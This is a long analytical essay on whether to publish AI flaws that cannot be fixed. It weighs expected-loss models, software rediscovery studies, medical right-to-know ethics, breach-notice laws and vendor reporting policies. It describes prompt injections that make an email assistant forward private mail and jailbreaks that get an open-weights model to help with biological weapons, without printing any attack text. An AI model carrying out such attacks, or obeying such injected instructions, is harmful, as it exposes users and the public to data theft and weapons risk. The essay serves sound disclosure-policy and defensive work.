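Suppose that L is 1,000, that an existence notice raises the attackers' chance by five percentage points, and that people can avoid a fifth of the loss once warned. If p is 0.6, the expected loss is 600 under silence, 520 after the notice and 800 after full detail, so the notice is the best choice and full detail is the worst. If p is 0.1, the figures are 100, 120 and 800, so the notice does slightly more harm than good.

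Full detail may help defenders more than a notice does, because a security team can use it to check whether a restriction works. If p is 0.6 and a notice lets people avoid 20 percent of the loss, full detail does better only if it lets them avoid more than 48 percent. Publishing the method to everyone adds a large and avoidable risk if the evaluator could instead give it privately to the teams that can use it.

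If nobody can act on the information, publishing a flaw lowers the expected loss only if it makes attackers less likely to know about the flaw, which it can't do. At best, the expected loss stays the same, when attackers would certainly have known about the flaw anyway. The case for publishing a finding that nobody can act on therefore has to rest on something other than immediate protection.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that publication leads to an earlier fix. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told eWeek, in *To Tell or Not to Tell*, that people confuse information about a vulnerability with the vulnerability itself, and that when everyone keeps quiet, "nothing improves". Publication can draw researchers to a problem and push a developer to spend money on it. Suppose the losses above recur every year, p is 0.6, and a fix arrives after three years with full publication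 but after five with silence. Total losses are then 3 × 800 = 2,400 with publication and 5 × 600 = 3,000 with silence, so publication does less harm overall even though it does more in each of the first three years. This argument fails if a fix is impossible, and it is weak if researchers are already working on the problem as hard as they can.

Some flaws also do harm without an attacker, as when a model is biased against a group. For such a flaw, p and q are both effectively 1, so publication helps if it lets people avoid any of the loss. Shevlane and Dafoe deal mainly with deliberate misuse, though they suggest their framework could cover accidents too. An evaluator who finds an accidental harm has much less reason to keep quiet about it, unless publication would also help someone cause it on purpose.

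### How often others find the same flaw

Evidence about how often someone else finds the same flaw comes mostly from ordinary software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, used records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability for which nobody has released a fix. The study measured how often someone else found and disclosed the vulnerabilities in this private collection. The median rate was 5.76 percent over a year and 0.87 percent over 90 days. Over the full 14 years, the overlap was 40 percent. The exploits and their underlying vulnerabilities had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

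These averages may understate the risk for a new flaw. About a quarter of the exploits lasted a year and a half or less, and Ablon and Bogart observe that when outsiders found a vulnerability, they often did so within the first year.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rediscovery rates in a larger and mostly public data set. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted one as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it. The rate was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These figures come from a revised version of the paper. An earlier version put Firefox at 17.1 percent, before Herr and colleagues removed duplicates that did not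 meet their criteria.

The two studies disagree partly because they used different vulnerabilities. RAND's came from skilled researchers who searched for flaws useful in covert operations, and other people may rarely search in the same places. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to the software's maker. Their figures are probably too low, because few people report a flaw after it has been patched, so they couldn't observe later duplicates. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the security company Exodus, disputed RAND's long lifetimes and said that in his experience the average was closer to one year.

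Neither study measures the chance that attackers know about the flaw, which the calculation depends on. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study counts flaws that become public, while critics of government secrecy worry about adversaries who find flaws and keep them secret. Herr and colleagues count people who reported the flaws they found, which criminals seldom do.

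If these rates did stand in for p, full publication without a fix would be very hard to defend. People would have to avoid more than 87 percent of the loss at a rate of 12.7 percent, and more than 94 percent at 5.76 percent. But an unfixed flaw stays open, so attackers have more time to find it. If the chance of discovery were a constant 12.7 percent a year, somebody would more likely than not have found the flaw by the sixth year. At 5.76 percent, this would take until the twelfth. Ablon and Bogart call vulnerabilities in products that the vendor no longer maintains "immortal", and flaws in published model weights are immortal in much the same way.

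### Attacks before and after publication

Some attackers know about flaws before they are published. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras searched records of files downloaded by 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities, then checked whether any had appeared before the vulnerability became public. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, and the early attacks on 11 of them were previously unknown. eWeek reported that the attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure; the average was 312 days.

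After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. The calculation above misses this because it treats attackers as a single group that either knows about the flaw or doesn't. If one careful group is already using the flaw against a few chosen targets, then p = 1, and the added harm from telling everyone else would come out as zero. If losses grew in proportion to attacks, that harm would be enormous.

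Losses probably grow much more slowly than the number of attacks. Many of the later attacks would have hit computers that already had the patch, whereas a group with a secret method can pick valuable targets that have no defence. The 100,000-fold increase is also the top of the range, and the sample contains only vulnerabilities that attackers used and that later became public, so it can't show how many flaws stayed both secret and unused. When a flaw has no fix, however, no computers are patched, so a large increase in attacks would do more damage than it does for an ordinary software flaw.

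The amount of detail disclosed also seems to matter. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed vulnerabilities with attacks on vulnerabilities disclosed in a limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed vulnerabilities spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the risk of a first attack was higher. This supports the assumption that q is higher for full disclosure than for limited disclosure, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be for AI systems.

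### Rediscovery with AI tools

The rediscovery studies date from 2017, before programmers could ask a language model to look for flaws. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley told an open-source security mailing list that the projects he worked on faced "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using such models. He was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a model had found, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, agreed, arguing that a model that can find a flaw for a well-meaning researcher can also find it for an attacker who asks a similar question. He would treat every flaw found this way as already public.

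This is the opinion of two practitioners, neither of whom gives a rediscovery rate. "Already public" is probably too strong, because two people may ask different models different questions about different parts of a program. But so many reports are reasonable evidence that many more people can now find flaws, and there's no reason to think they are all honest. The 2017 rates are therefore probably too low for 2026, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

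Faster rediscovery raises p, which makes publication easier to justify and a long embargo less useful. It may also raise q for an existence notice, if attackers can use AI tools to work out what the notice left out. With p at 0.6, a notice that raises the attackers' chance to 0.65 must help people avoid 8 percent of the loss to justify publication, while one that raises it to 0.9 must help them avoid a third. Evaluators who rely on withholding details should first check how quickly a capable model could reconstruct them from the notice.

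Stanley also warned that companies may train their models on what users type, which could reveal a secret finding to other users. Bachmeyer advised people who work on embargoed flaws to use only models that run on their own machines.

### Locks and processors

Security researchers have published flaws without a cheap fix before. Many large buildings use locks that a single master key can open. In 2003 Matt Blaze published research showing that someone with one ordinary key to such a building could derive the master key. Shevlane and Dafoe quote his warning that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of replacing the master-keyed system with a different kind. Locksmiths accused Blaze, who came from computer security, of being irresponsible. Building owners willing to pay for new locks could act on his finding. Tenants could do much less, and anyone with an ordinary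 key and bad intentions could learn how to derive the master key.

Spectre is a closer precedent, because the people who disclosed it had partial mitigations ready. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and working ahead. Spectre exploits this to let one program infer another's secrets. Removing the whole class of flaws would have meant redesigning the processors or giving up much of their speed, neither of which was practical for machines already in use.

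Researchers told chip makers about Spectre privately in mid-2017. Companies then prepared changes to operating systems, browsers and the processors' updatable code, which made known attacks harder but sometimes slowed computers down. The researchers published in January 2018, about a week earlier than planned, because outsiders had begun to guess at Spectre and a related flaw called Meltdown from public changes to Linux. New variants of Spectre kept appearing for years, but no widespread attacks using it are publicly known.

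Waiting to publish Spectre made sense even though no full fix was coming, because the companies used the time to prepare mitigations. Cloud providers, which run many customers' programs on the same processors, could install these as soon as the news came out. The early publication also shows that secrecy has limits, since companies cannot easily distribute a mitigation to millions of machines without revealing something about the flaw. An evaluator can cite Spectre as a precedent for waiting only if there is a partial remedy to wait for.

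### From software to AI

Some of this evidence carries over to AI fairly directly. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that when a protocol has a vulnerability, every program that implements it is vulnerable too. The same is true of algorithms. When cryptographers found weaknesses in the Data Encryption Standard in the early 1990s, every protocol that used the standard inherited them. Similarly, if a weakness comes from how language models handle text, every product built on them may inherit it. A single publication can then both warn the users of many products and alert attackers to many targets.

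Spring and colleagues also found no clear line of communication between the researchers who know about flaws in machine-learning algorithms and the people who operate systems that use them. If that is still true, operators may not know about a flaw that has been in the research literature for years. This is close to the best case for an existence notice, because attackers who follow the literature would already know about the flaw, so p would be high, and a plain warning to operators could raise s while barely changing q.

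The rediscovery rates apply less well to AI, because they count reports of the same software bug. The nearest equivalent in AI is a single instance of a flaw, such as a particular jailbreak. Two attackers can succeed with different jailbreaks, so a low duplicate rate would not show that the danger is low. Ablon and Bogart point out that in software, a small overlap may mean vulnerabilities are so numerous that another one usually exists, in which case disclosing and patching one protects people only modestly. By the same reasoning, keeping one jailbreak secret does little to protect people from a skilled attacker who can find another, though it does more against an unskilled attacker who needs somebody else's.

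Developers of hosted models can also watch for attempts to use a published flaw and close the accounts responsible, which lock owners cannot do. Attackers who know about the flaw may therefore be unable to use it for long.

The answer therefore depends largely on whether the people at risk could protect themselves if they knew. A mail service that learns of the email assistant's weakness can stop the assistant from sending mail and avoid much of the loss, so a notice is easy to justify even if it helps a few attackers. But if an evaluator finds a jailbreak that makes a model with published weights give useful help with a biological weapon, the people at risk are the general public, who could do almost nothing with the warning. Publishing the jailbreak's text would put them in more danger unless attackers are nearly certain to have it already.

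## Do people have a right to know about a risk they cannot remove?

If nobody can use a warning to reduce their losses, an evaluator can't defend publication as a form of protection. The usual alternative is to say that people have a right to know about the risks they bear, even if the knowledge doesn't make them safer. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People exposed to a risk are entitled to decide whether to accept it.
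2. They can't decide about a risk they have never heard of.
3. The lack of a fix still leaves them choices. They can stop using the system, use it for less, or prepare for the harm.
4. Whoever knows about the risk should therefore tell them.

The first step is too strong, because people impose small risks on each other all the time. Drivers, for example, don't ask pedestrians for permission. The step is more convincing when one party profits from the risk and the other could easily decline it, as when a company sells an email assistant to a doctor. The third step is true of the doctor but hardly true of the doctor's patients. The conclusion also doesn't specify who has to disclose the risk. The company that sells the assistant has moral obligations to its customers that an outside evaluator may not share.

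A notice that the problem exists, with some estimate of the risk, would usually satisfy even a strong right to know. To decide whether to accept the risk, the doctor needs to know what could happen, in what circumstances, and roughly how often. Seeing the text of a hostile email that works would not help with that decision.

### When "fixed" misleads

The security researcher Michael Bargury made a version of this argument in April 2025, in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. AI companies were asking researchers to report successful prompt injections privately, as they would report a software vulnerability. Bargury objects that prompt injection can't be fixed. A company that blocks the reported prompt does little for its users, because another one that works will surface, often the same day. If the company announces that it has fixed the vulnerability,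 its customers stop worrying about a weakness that is still there.

Bargury regards the weakness as a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user, so every company that sells an agent has made some trade between power and risk. Users have to live with that trade, and Bargury thinks organisations can't make an informed choice about it without vivid examples of what could go wrong. He still thinks vulnerability disclosure is useful when a company has taken a risk without realising it, but he wants such reports to address the agent's architecture rather than a single prompt.

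He would treat prompt injection like malware. Malware is an inherent risk of general-purpose operating systems, so researchers who find a new variant publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, as soon as possible instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple. Nobody claims that adding one hash to a blocklist "fixes" malware.

The comparison is a good argument against the word "fixed" but a weaker one for publishing prompts. Defenders can use a hash to recognise a file, but nobody can use it to rebuild the file. A hash of a hostile email would be nearly useless to defenders, because an attacker could change the hash by changing one word. Publishing the email itself would give attackers a working text. A video of an agent forwarding someone's private mail would provide the vivid example without revealing the text. The claim that a new prompt appears the same day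 is also dated, since the most resistant models are now much harder to attack than any model was in early 2025.

Bargury focuses mainly on organisations that deploy agents, which can restrict an agent or do without it. Medical ethicists have spent longer on the harder case, in which a person who is told about a risk may be unable to act on the information.

### The actionability standard in medicine

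Researchers who scan brains or sequence genomes sometimes notice something about a participant that they weren't looking for, such as a tumour or a gene variant linked to a disease. Ethicists call these incidental findings. In 1999 a US national bioethics commission recommended that researchers disclose findings only in exceptional circumstances, when the finding was valid and confirmed, it had significant implications for the participant's health, and a way to treat or ease the problem was readily available. Monette's *"Actionability" and the Ethics of Communicating Results to Study Participants* describes the recommendation in a review of the debate.

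Versions of this standard are still common. Schaefer and Savulescu (2018), in *The Right to Know*, call it the best-medical-interests standard and identify three criteria: validity, significance for health or reproduction, and whether a clinician could do anything about the problem. Under the last criterion, researchers would withhold most of the medical results that resemble an AI finding no one can act on.

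Much depends on what counts as acting on a finding. Monette describes a proposal that extends "actionable" beyond established medical treatment to changes that patients make for their own health, and to decisions about how to live. Someone who learns of an untreatable disorder that destroys eyesight, for example, can avoid a career that requires good vision. Under this proposal, a finding is actionable only for particular people in particular situations. Whether the email assistant's flaw is actionable likewise depends on the person and their situation.

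Ethicists use the term personal utility for the value a test result has outside medical care. The standard example is the ε4 variant of the APOE gene, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. *Now is the time*, which argues for wider APOE testing, acknowledges that carrying ε4 does not change the medical care of someone without symptoms. Even so, people who learned they carried it have changed their diet and exercise and planned for the future. Some of this may only comfort them, since no lifestyle change has been proven to prevent the disease.

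A result can also become medically useful later. Researchers told participants their APOE status in a trial that began in 2000, when doctors could do nothing with the information. *CONNECT 4 APOE* (Bradbury, Egleston and colleagues, 2025) reported that testing was by then commonplace for patients considering new Alzheimer's drugs, because ε4 carriers have a higher risk of side effects. Guidelines can be slow to catch up. *Demographic, clinical and Alzheimer's disease risk characteristics* (Rosenich, Olver and colleagues, 2025) reported that Australian clinical guidelines still discouraged disclosure. An evaluator who withholds a finding because nobody can act on it has a similar reason to revisit the decision periodically.

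### From a right not to know to a right to know

Most writers on incidental findings accept that people have a right not to know. Some people would rather not learn that they will develop an incurable disease, and a researcher who tells them anyway wrongs them. Schaefer and Savulescu argue that the usual reasons for this right also support a right to know.

One reason to let people choose whether to learn about a risk they cannot remove is that the choice affects their interests. Bad news can cause anxiety or make insurance harder to get, but ignorance can also do harm, because people who hear nothing may assume that all is well. The person concerned is often the best judge of which would be worse. Another reason is privacy, understood as control over information about oneself, which includes being able to ask for the information or refuse it. The most common reason is autonomy, because a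 researcher who forces news on a participant or withholds it takes a decision away from them.

Research participants seem to want the choice. Schaefer and Savulescu cite a 2006 survey of 105 people in brain-imaging studies, in which 97 percent wanted to hear about an incurable cancer and 91 percent wanted to hear even about a benign abnormality.

A right to know still requires someone with a duty to tell. Monette reports one view on which researchers have a duty to rescue when a result shows a high probability of a serious condition and an effective treatment is readily available. That duty does not cover non-actionable findings. Schaefer and Savulescu appeal instead to reciprocity, arguing that researchers should help participants learn something because participants have done the same for them. An AI company has a similar duty to the users who pay it or supply it with data. An independent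 evaluator usually has no such relationship with users, so it probably has a duty to tell them only if the company stays silent.

### Will people understand the finding?

Schaefer and Savulescu propose a two-stage test for which findings to disclose. Under this test, researchers should return any finding that serves the participant's medical interests. They should return other findings only if participants can be expected to understand them, because hearing a fact is different from understanding it.

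Schaefer and Savulescu give the example of a gene variant that doubles the chance of a rare condition from 0.5 to 1 percent. If participants fixed on the word "doubled" and concluded that they would probably develop the condition, they would overestimate their risk by a factor of at least fifty. Withholding the result would then leave them better informed than disclosing it. Schaefer and Savulescu say that researchers who withhold a result for this reason need sound data, not just a suspicion, that disclosure would leave people with a worse understanding than they had before. If researchers can't afford to explain the results properly, participants could agree in advance to receive findings they might misunderstand, which Schaefer and Savulescu call metaconsent.

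People could easily underestimate or overestimate the risk that an AI finding describes. A doctor who learns that an attack succeeds 0.2 percent of the time may ignore it, though even that rate matters when attackers can write to thousands of mailboxes. Another doctor may conclude from the same notice that strangers already have all their mail. The announcements that Bargury complains about also do poorly on the comprehension test, because a customer who believes that a company has fixed prompt injection understands the risk less well than one who has read nothing.

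Someone has to judge what people will understand, possibly with little evidence. *Ethical values supporting the disclosure of incidental and secondary findings* describes focus groups with professionals from all eight Belgian centres for medical genetics. Their assumptions about patients' genetic literacy were an important factor in how they weighed disclosure. Schaefer and Savulescu would want data instead of assumptions. The problem is worse for an AI developer, which has a commercial reason to assume that its customers would misunderstand a flaw in its product.

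Some findings are hard to explain because the researchers don't know what they mean. Hofmann (2016), in *Incidental findings of uncertain significance*, points out that guidelines urge researchers to report supposedly accurate and actionable findings, many of which are neither. Kim, Hsu and colleagues, in *Incidental Findings in Deep Phenotyping Research*, discuss studies that use algorithms to look for patterns in texts, location data and wearable device readings. These studies produce many findings, all probabilistic, and how much to trust each one depends on the accuracy of an algorithm that the study is still testing.

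AI evaluators often face similar uncertainty about what a result means. A high attack success rate on a benchmark may indicate a serious danger, or only that the benchmark's attacks happen to work well on one model. But uncertainty and the lack of a fix are separate objections to disclosure. An evaluator can be willing to disclose findings that no one can act on and still insist on repeating the test before telling anyone.

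### The REVEAL trial

The best evidence on whether such news distresses people comes from REVEAL, a trial of APOE disclosure that began in 2000. In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (2009), Green, Roberts and colleagues recruited adults without symptoms who had a parent with the disease. They randomly assigned 111 people to learn their APOE result and 51 not to. Both groups received risk estimates based on family history, and a genetic counsellor explained beforehand that the test had no medical benefit. The researchers measured anxiety, depression and distress about the test after six weeks, six months and a year, and treated a difference of five points on any scale as clinically meaningful.

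| Average score over the year | Not told | Told | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–63) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.1 (−1.0 to 1.2) |
| Depression (0–60) | 8.7 | 8.8 | 0.1 (−1.7 to 1.8) |
| Distress about the test (0–75) | 7.5 | 6.9 | −0.7 (−3.3 to 2.0) |

The group who were told their results includes people who received good news, so the carriers' scores matter more. On the distress scale, a score of 20 or more may indicate significant distress. Six weeks after learning that they had the ε4 variant, carriers averaged 9.4, compared with 6.7 for people who weren't told their results. By six months, the averages were 8.6 for carriers and 8.9 for those who weren't told. Not knowing also seems to have bothered people, since 16 percent of those who weren't told withdrew from the study, compared with 5 percent of those who were.

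Averages can hide bad reactions in a few people. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, a systematic review, includes an earlier study in which 8 of 27 carriers said they felt depressed a month after hearing their result, and 4 still did at ten months. None of the non-carriers reported this. REVEAL was too small to rule out rare harms. If one carrier in a hundred had a severe reaction, a group of 53 carriers would have about a 59 percent chance of containing no such case.

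Knowing may also have effects that distress scales don't measure. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, a later review, reports that disclosure worsened people's view of their own memory and their performance on objective memory tests.

REVEAL's participants were also unusually well placed to cope. They had chosen to take part and averaged almost 17 years of education, and the researchers had screened out people with high anxiety or depression. Someone who reads about a flaw in the news has had no such preparation. But counselling may matter less than expected. According to press reports collected by Genomes2People, a genetics research programme, Green later found that carriers fared just as well without it. Participants who received information about heart disease alongside their Alzheimer's result reportedly found it reassuring,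 because they could do something about at least one of the two.

People may overestimate how bad they would feel after receiving bad news. In *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk*, healthy adults reported worry and sadness at hypothetical APOE results, even low-risk ones, while studies of real disclosure have found little short-term depression or anxiety. A developer who predicts that a warning will cause panic is also guessing at a reaction it hasn't observed. Most people would presumably find a flaw in an email assistant less upsetting than a raised risk of dementia, so distress is a weak reason for silence about such a flaw. It could be a better reason for silence about a finding that suggests a threat to many people's lives.

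### What people do with the news

In *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior*, Zick, Mathews and colleagues (2005) followed 148 of the REVEAL participants for a year. Almost 17 percent of the carriers changed their long-term care insurance, compared with about 4 percent of people who weren't told their results and 2 percent of non-carriers. After adjusting for age, education and other factors, Zick and colleagues estimated that carriers were 5.76 times as likely to make a change as people who weren't told. They found no significant differences in health, life or disability insurance.

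These percentages represent about eight carriers, two people who weren't told, and one non-carrier. Zick and colleagues call the result "only suggestive", but it fits the third step of the right-to-know argument, because some carriers apparently prepared for the cost of a disease they could do nothing about.

Their preparation may have come at other people's expense. Insurers didn't know the test results, so if many carriers bought cover at ordinary prices, premiums could rise for everyone. Similarly, a mail service that learns of a weakness in its AI assistant might restrict the assistant, but it might instead rewrite its contracts so that customers bear the losses. Disclosure would then protect the service but leave its customers worse off.

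### Notices about data breaches

Data breaches are a closer parallel in one respect, because a company that tells customers it has lost their records can't get those records back. But the customers can still protect themselves by closing accounts or asking a credit agency to block new loans in their name. Lawmakers have defended breach-notification laws partly on the grounds that consumers have a right to know, and partly in the hope that embarrassment would push companies to improve security.

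In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches in the United States by 6.1 percent on average. They had estimated 5.7 percent in an earlier version. They used reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. By the end of that period 45 states had adopted a law, at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes elsewhere, while allowing for fixed differences between states and for national trends.

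The estimate can't show whether the benefit came from customers protecting themselves or from companies improving their security. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after the laws, which counts against the explanation that companies improved their security. The explanation that customers protected themselves is also uncertain. Kesari (2024) examined identity theft reports since 2000, comparing each state with a weighted mix of other states. According to the abstract, as reproduced by the consumer group Public Citizen, basic requirements to notify consumers had only small effects, while requirements to notify state regulators reduced the rate of identity theft reports by about 10 percent.

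Kesari also found that laws requiring companies to report even low-risk breaches raised the rate of identity theft reports by 4 percent. People who received many unimportant notices may have stopped reading them, or the extra notices may have led people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. Both explanations fit because the data count reports rather than thefts.

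The law professor Fred Cate, whom Romanosky and colleagues quote, made a more basic objection. He argued that if breaches really cause harm, "then notices are too little", because they shift the burden to somebody else. If breaches don't cause harm, notices are an unnecessary cost. His first point applies to the email assistant. A company that warns its customers but changes nothing leaves each of them to deal with a problem that it could reduce for all of them. That is a good reason to demand restrictions as well, but not to drop the warning.

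### Do warnings about AI change what users do?

Warnings about AI errors seem to change people's beliefs more readily than their behaviour. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that checked each of a chatbot's answers with a second AI model. The tool flagged problems such as overconfidence, flattery and possibly made-up content, and highlighted the relevant passage. After two weeks, nearly all the participants said they were more aware of potential harms from AI, but this didn't necessarily lead to any discernible change in behaviour. Some did report a change, including one who stopped putting so much emotion into prompts after noticing how often the chatbot flattered them.

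Disclaimers may do even less. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer in one of three positions, or with none, and collected 378 ratings. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This is weak evidence, because participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so the question was evidently measuring something else. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its own limits, which raised their confidence in it.

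The kind of warning probably matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues about a particular answer, such as an expression of uncertainty, from cues about how accurate an AI system is in a given context. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites other research showing that uncertainty in an answer can reduce reliance on it, but its own results for general messages about language models were more mixed. Earlier work even found that information about a system's accuracy could increase reliance.

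An existence notice is a general message, so evaluators shouldn't expect it to make users much more careful. But these studies mostly concern answers that may be wrong, which require the user to stay alert in every conversation. A notice about the email assistant can give users a single action to take, such as switching off the sending function. People may well find it easier to change a setting once than to doubt every answer, though none of these studies tested that.

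### Too many warnings, or none

People also stop noticing warnings they see often. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) summarises research on security and privacy notices, most of which finds that users dismiss them more often than they should. Some researchers attribute this to habituation, where people respond less to a notice after seeing it frequently. Others think users misunderstand the warning or the system behind it. A participant in *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (2025) said that repeated warnings "can become numbing". The participant expected to ignore warnings about a room's layout but to pay attention if a photo revealed a home address.

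An evaluator that published a notice for every successful prompt injection would probably tire its readers quickly. One notice for the whole class of flaw would avoid much of that fatigue.

Silence also affects how vigilant people are. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors living in China, describes people who faced a constant and mostly invisible danger without receiving any warnings. Some learned more about the threat, took more precise precautions and became less afraid, with good reason. Others relaxed because nothing bad had visibly happened for a long time. The defectors were in far more danger than someone using an email assistant, but it seems likely that ordinary users would also relax for this reason. A stranger who copies private mail leaves no obvious trace, so a doctor may use the assistant for a year, notice nothing and take this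 as evidence that it is safe.

### Where the medical comparison fails

Medical researchers can weigh disclosure of a test result by its effects on the patient, because the result is no use to an attacker. AI evaluators also have to consider what attackers could learn from a public notice about a flaw.

An AI finding is also about a product, not a person. This removes much of the privacy argument, because a flaw in an email assistant isn't personal information about the doctor who uses it. The developer might even claim that the information belongs to the company. The autonomy argument loses some force too, since learning about the flaw doesn't help the doctor understand who they are. The doctor still has an interest in making a good decision, and in some ways that interest is stronger than in the medical case. A company chose the assistant's design and profits from it, and customers can buy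 something else, none of which is true of a patient's genes.

A medical researcher can ask participants in advance what they want to hear, a practice called metaconsent. A public notice reaches people who would rather not have read it, and there is no obvious way to ask a newspaper's readers beforehand. This probably does little harm when the finding is about an office product. A wish not to know also carries less weight when other people bear part of the risk. If a doctor prefers not to hear about a flaw in an AI assistant that handles patients' correspondence, the correspondence stays exposed and the patients have no say.

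### People who never chose the system

The patients are the hardest case for the right-to-know argument because they don't use the assistant themselves, so they can't respond to a warning by giving it up. Knowing about a risk also doesn't amount to consenting to it. If the doctor reads a warning and keeps using the assistant, the doctor has accepted a risk partly on the patients' behalf.

A patient who knew that their doctor's email assistant follows strangers' instructions could telephone instead of writing. But a general notice that email assistants do this wouldn't tell the patient whether the doctor uses one. Only the doctor or the mail service can disclose that. Third parties' right to know therefore has to include knowing which systems handle their information, which the evaluator usually can't tell them.

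People who can't protect themselves may still benefit if disclosure puts pressure on someone who can. In the United States, companies that pollute above a certain threshold must tell the Environmental Protection Agency what they release and how much. People who live near a factory can't shut it down, and moving house is expensive. According to studies that Romanosky and colleagues summarise, the first of these disclosures reduced polluters' share prices by 0.3 percent in one day, a loss of about $4.1 million in market value for each firm. The firms whose share prices fell the most later cut their emissions the most. This suggests that neighbours can gain from disclosure without doing anything themselves, although the falls may not have caused the cuts, since the worst polluters may also have had the easiest cuts to make.

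Investors could see from those reports how much each firm had released. A general notice that some AI assistants are vulnerable would put little pressure on any particular company. Third parties would gain more from a notice that named the products and listed the restrictions each company had refused to adopt. Kesari's result for regulators also supports disclosure that puts pressure on companies, because a regulator can require changes on behalf of people who will never hear about the flaw.

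A jailbreak that gets a model with published weights to help with weapons endangers the general public, who can do almost nothing to protect themselves. They can still press their governments to act and object when another company plans to publish such a model. To do that, they need to know that the danger exists and how serious it is. They don't need the jailbreak itself, so their right to know doesn't justify publishing it.

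## What do developers and evaluators do with such findings now?

An evaluator who finds a jailbreak that helps with weapons, and who accepts that its text should stay private, would normally report it to the company that makes the model. Many AI companies have no way to receive such a report. Several of the largest have a reporting channel but exclude jailbreaks from it.

### What 264 companies accept

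Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine kinds of AI product. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on platforms that host reporting programmes, and through web searches, and collected 168 documents. They also compared archived versions to see how the policies had changed up to August 2025.

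Ninety-six of the companies (36 percent) had no public channel for security reports. Another 8 percent gave only a contact address, and 16 percent had a policy but paid nothing for reports. The remaining 40 percent ran a bug bounty, which pays researchers for valid reports. Only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that build models, about half mentioned AI flaws or products, and only 8 percent had no channel.

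Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies put particular AI flaws in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
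| Hallucination (made-up content) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These numbers are small, and they cover only policies that mention the flaw in question. A company may also accept reports of flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched prompt injections although its policy doesn't mention AI flaws.

Companies nearly always accept reports of model extraction, probably because it threatens their own intellectual property. They are much less willing to accept reports of harmful content, which mostly harms other people. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the publicly reported AI incidents in the study, but only 5 percent of the companies treated such problems as reportable. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably overstates the harms that journalists notice.

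Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 proactive, because these companies say which AI flaws people may report and how, and 115 silent, because their policies don't address AI flaws. They call the other 103 restrictive, which makes the group sound more hostile than it is. Only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports, and one of the seven, the bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many may be young firms that haven't set one up.

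Some proactive companies don't treat reports of AI problems as security matters. Eight of the 46 companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed these reports to a separate form or address and paid nothing for them.

### Why companies turn reports away

Companies give several reasons in their policies for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the flaws had too little demonstrable impact, and seven said the supposed attack was only the model behaving as expected. Five said researchers couldn't reproduce the results reliably, and four considered the risk low. Only two said they couldn't patch the flaw.

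Those two reasons matter most for findings without a fix. OpenAI wrote that model problems don't suit a bounty because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible" and that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". Piao and colleagues conclude that some companies are shipping products they acknowledge they can never fix, or at least not directly.

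Companies run bounty programmes to buy reports that lead to repairs. A report of a flaw the company can't repair seems to have no use, so the company puts such flaws out of scope. Researchers may therefore find it harder to report a fundamental flaw than a minor one.

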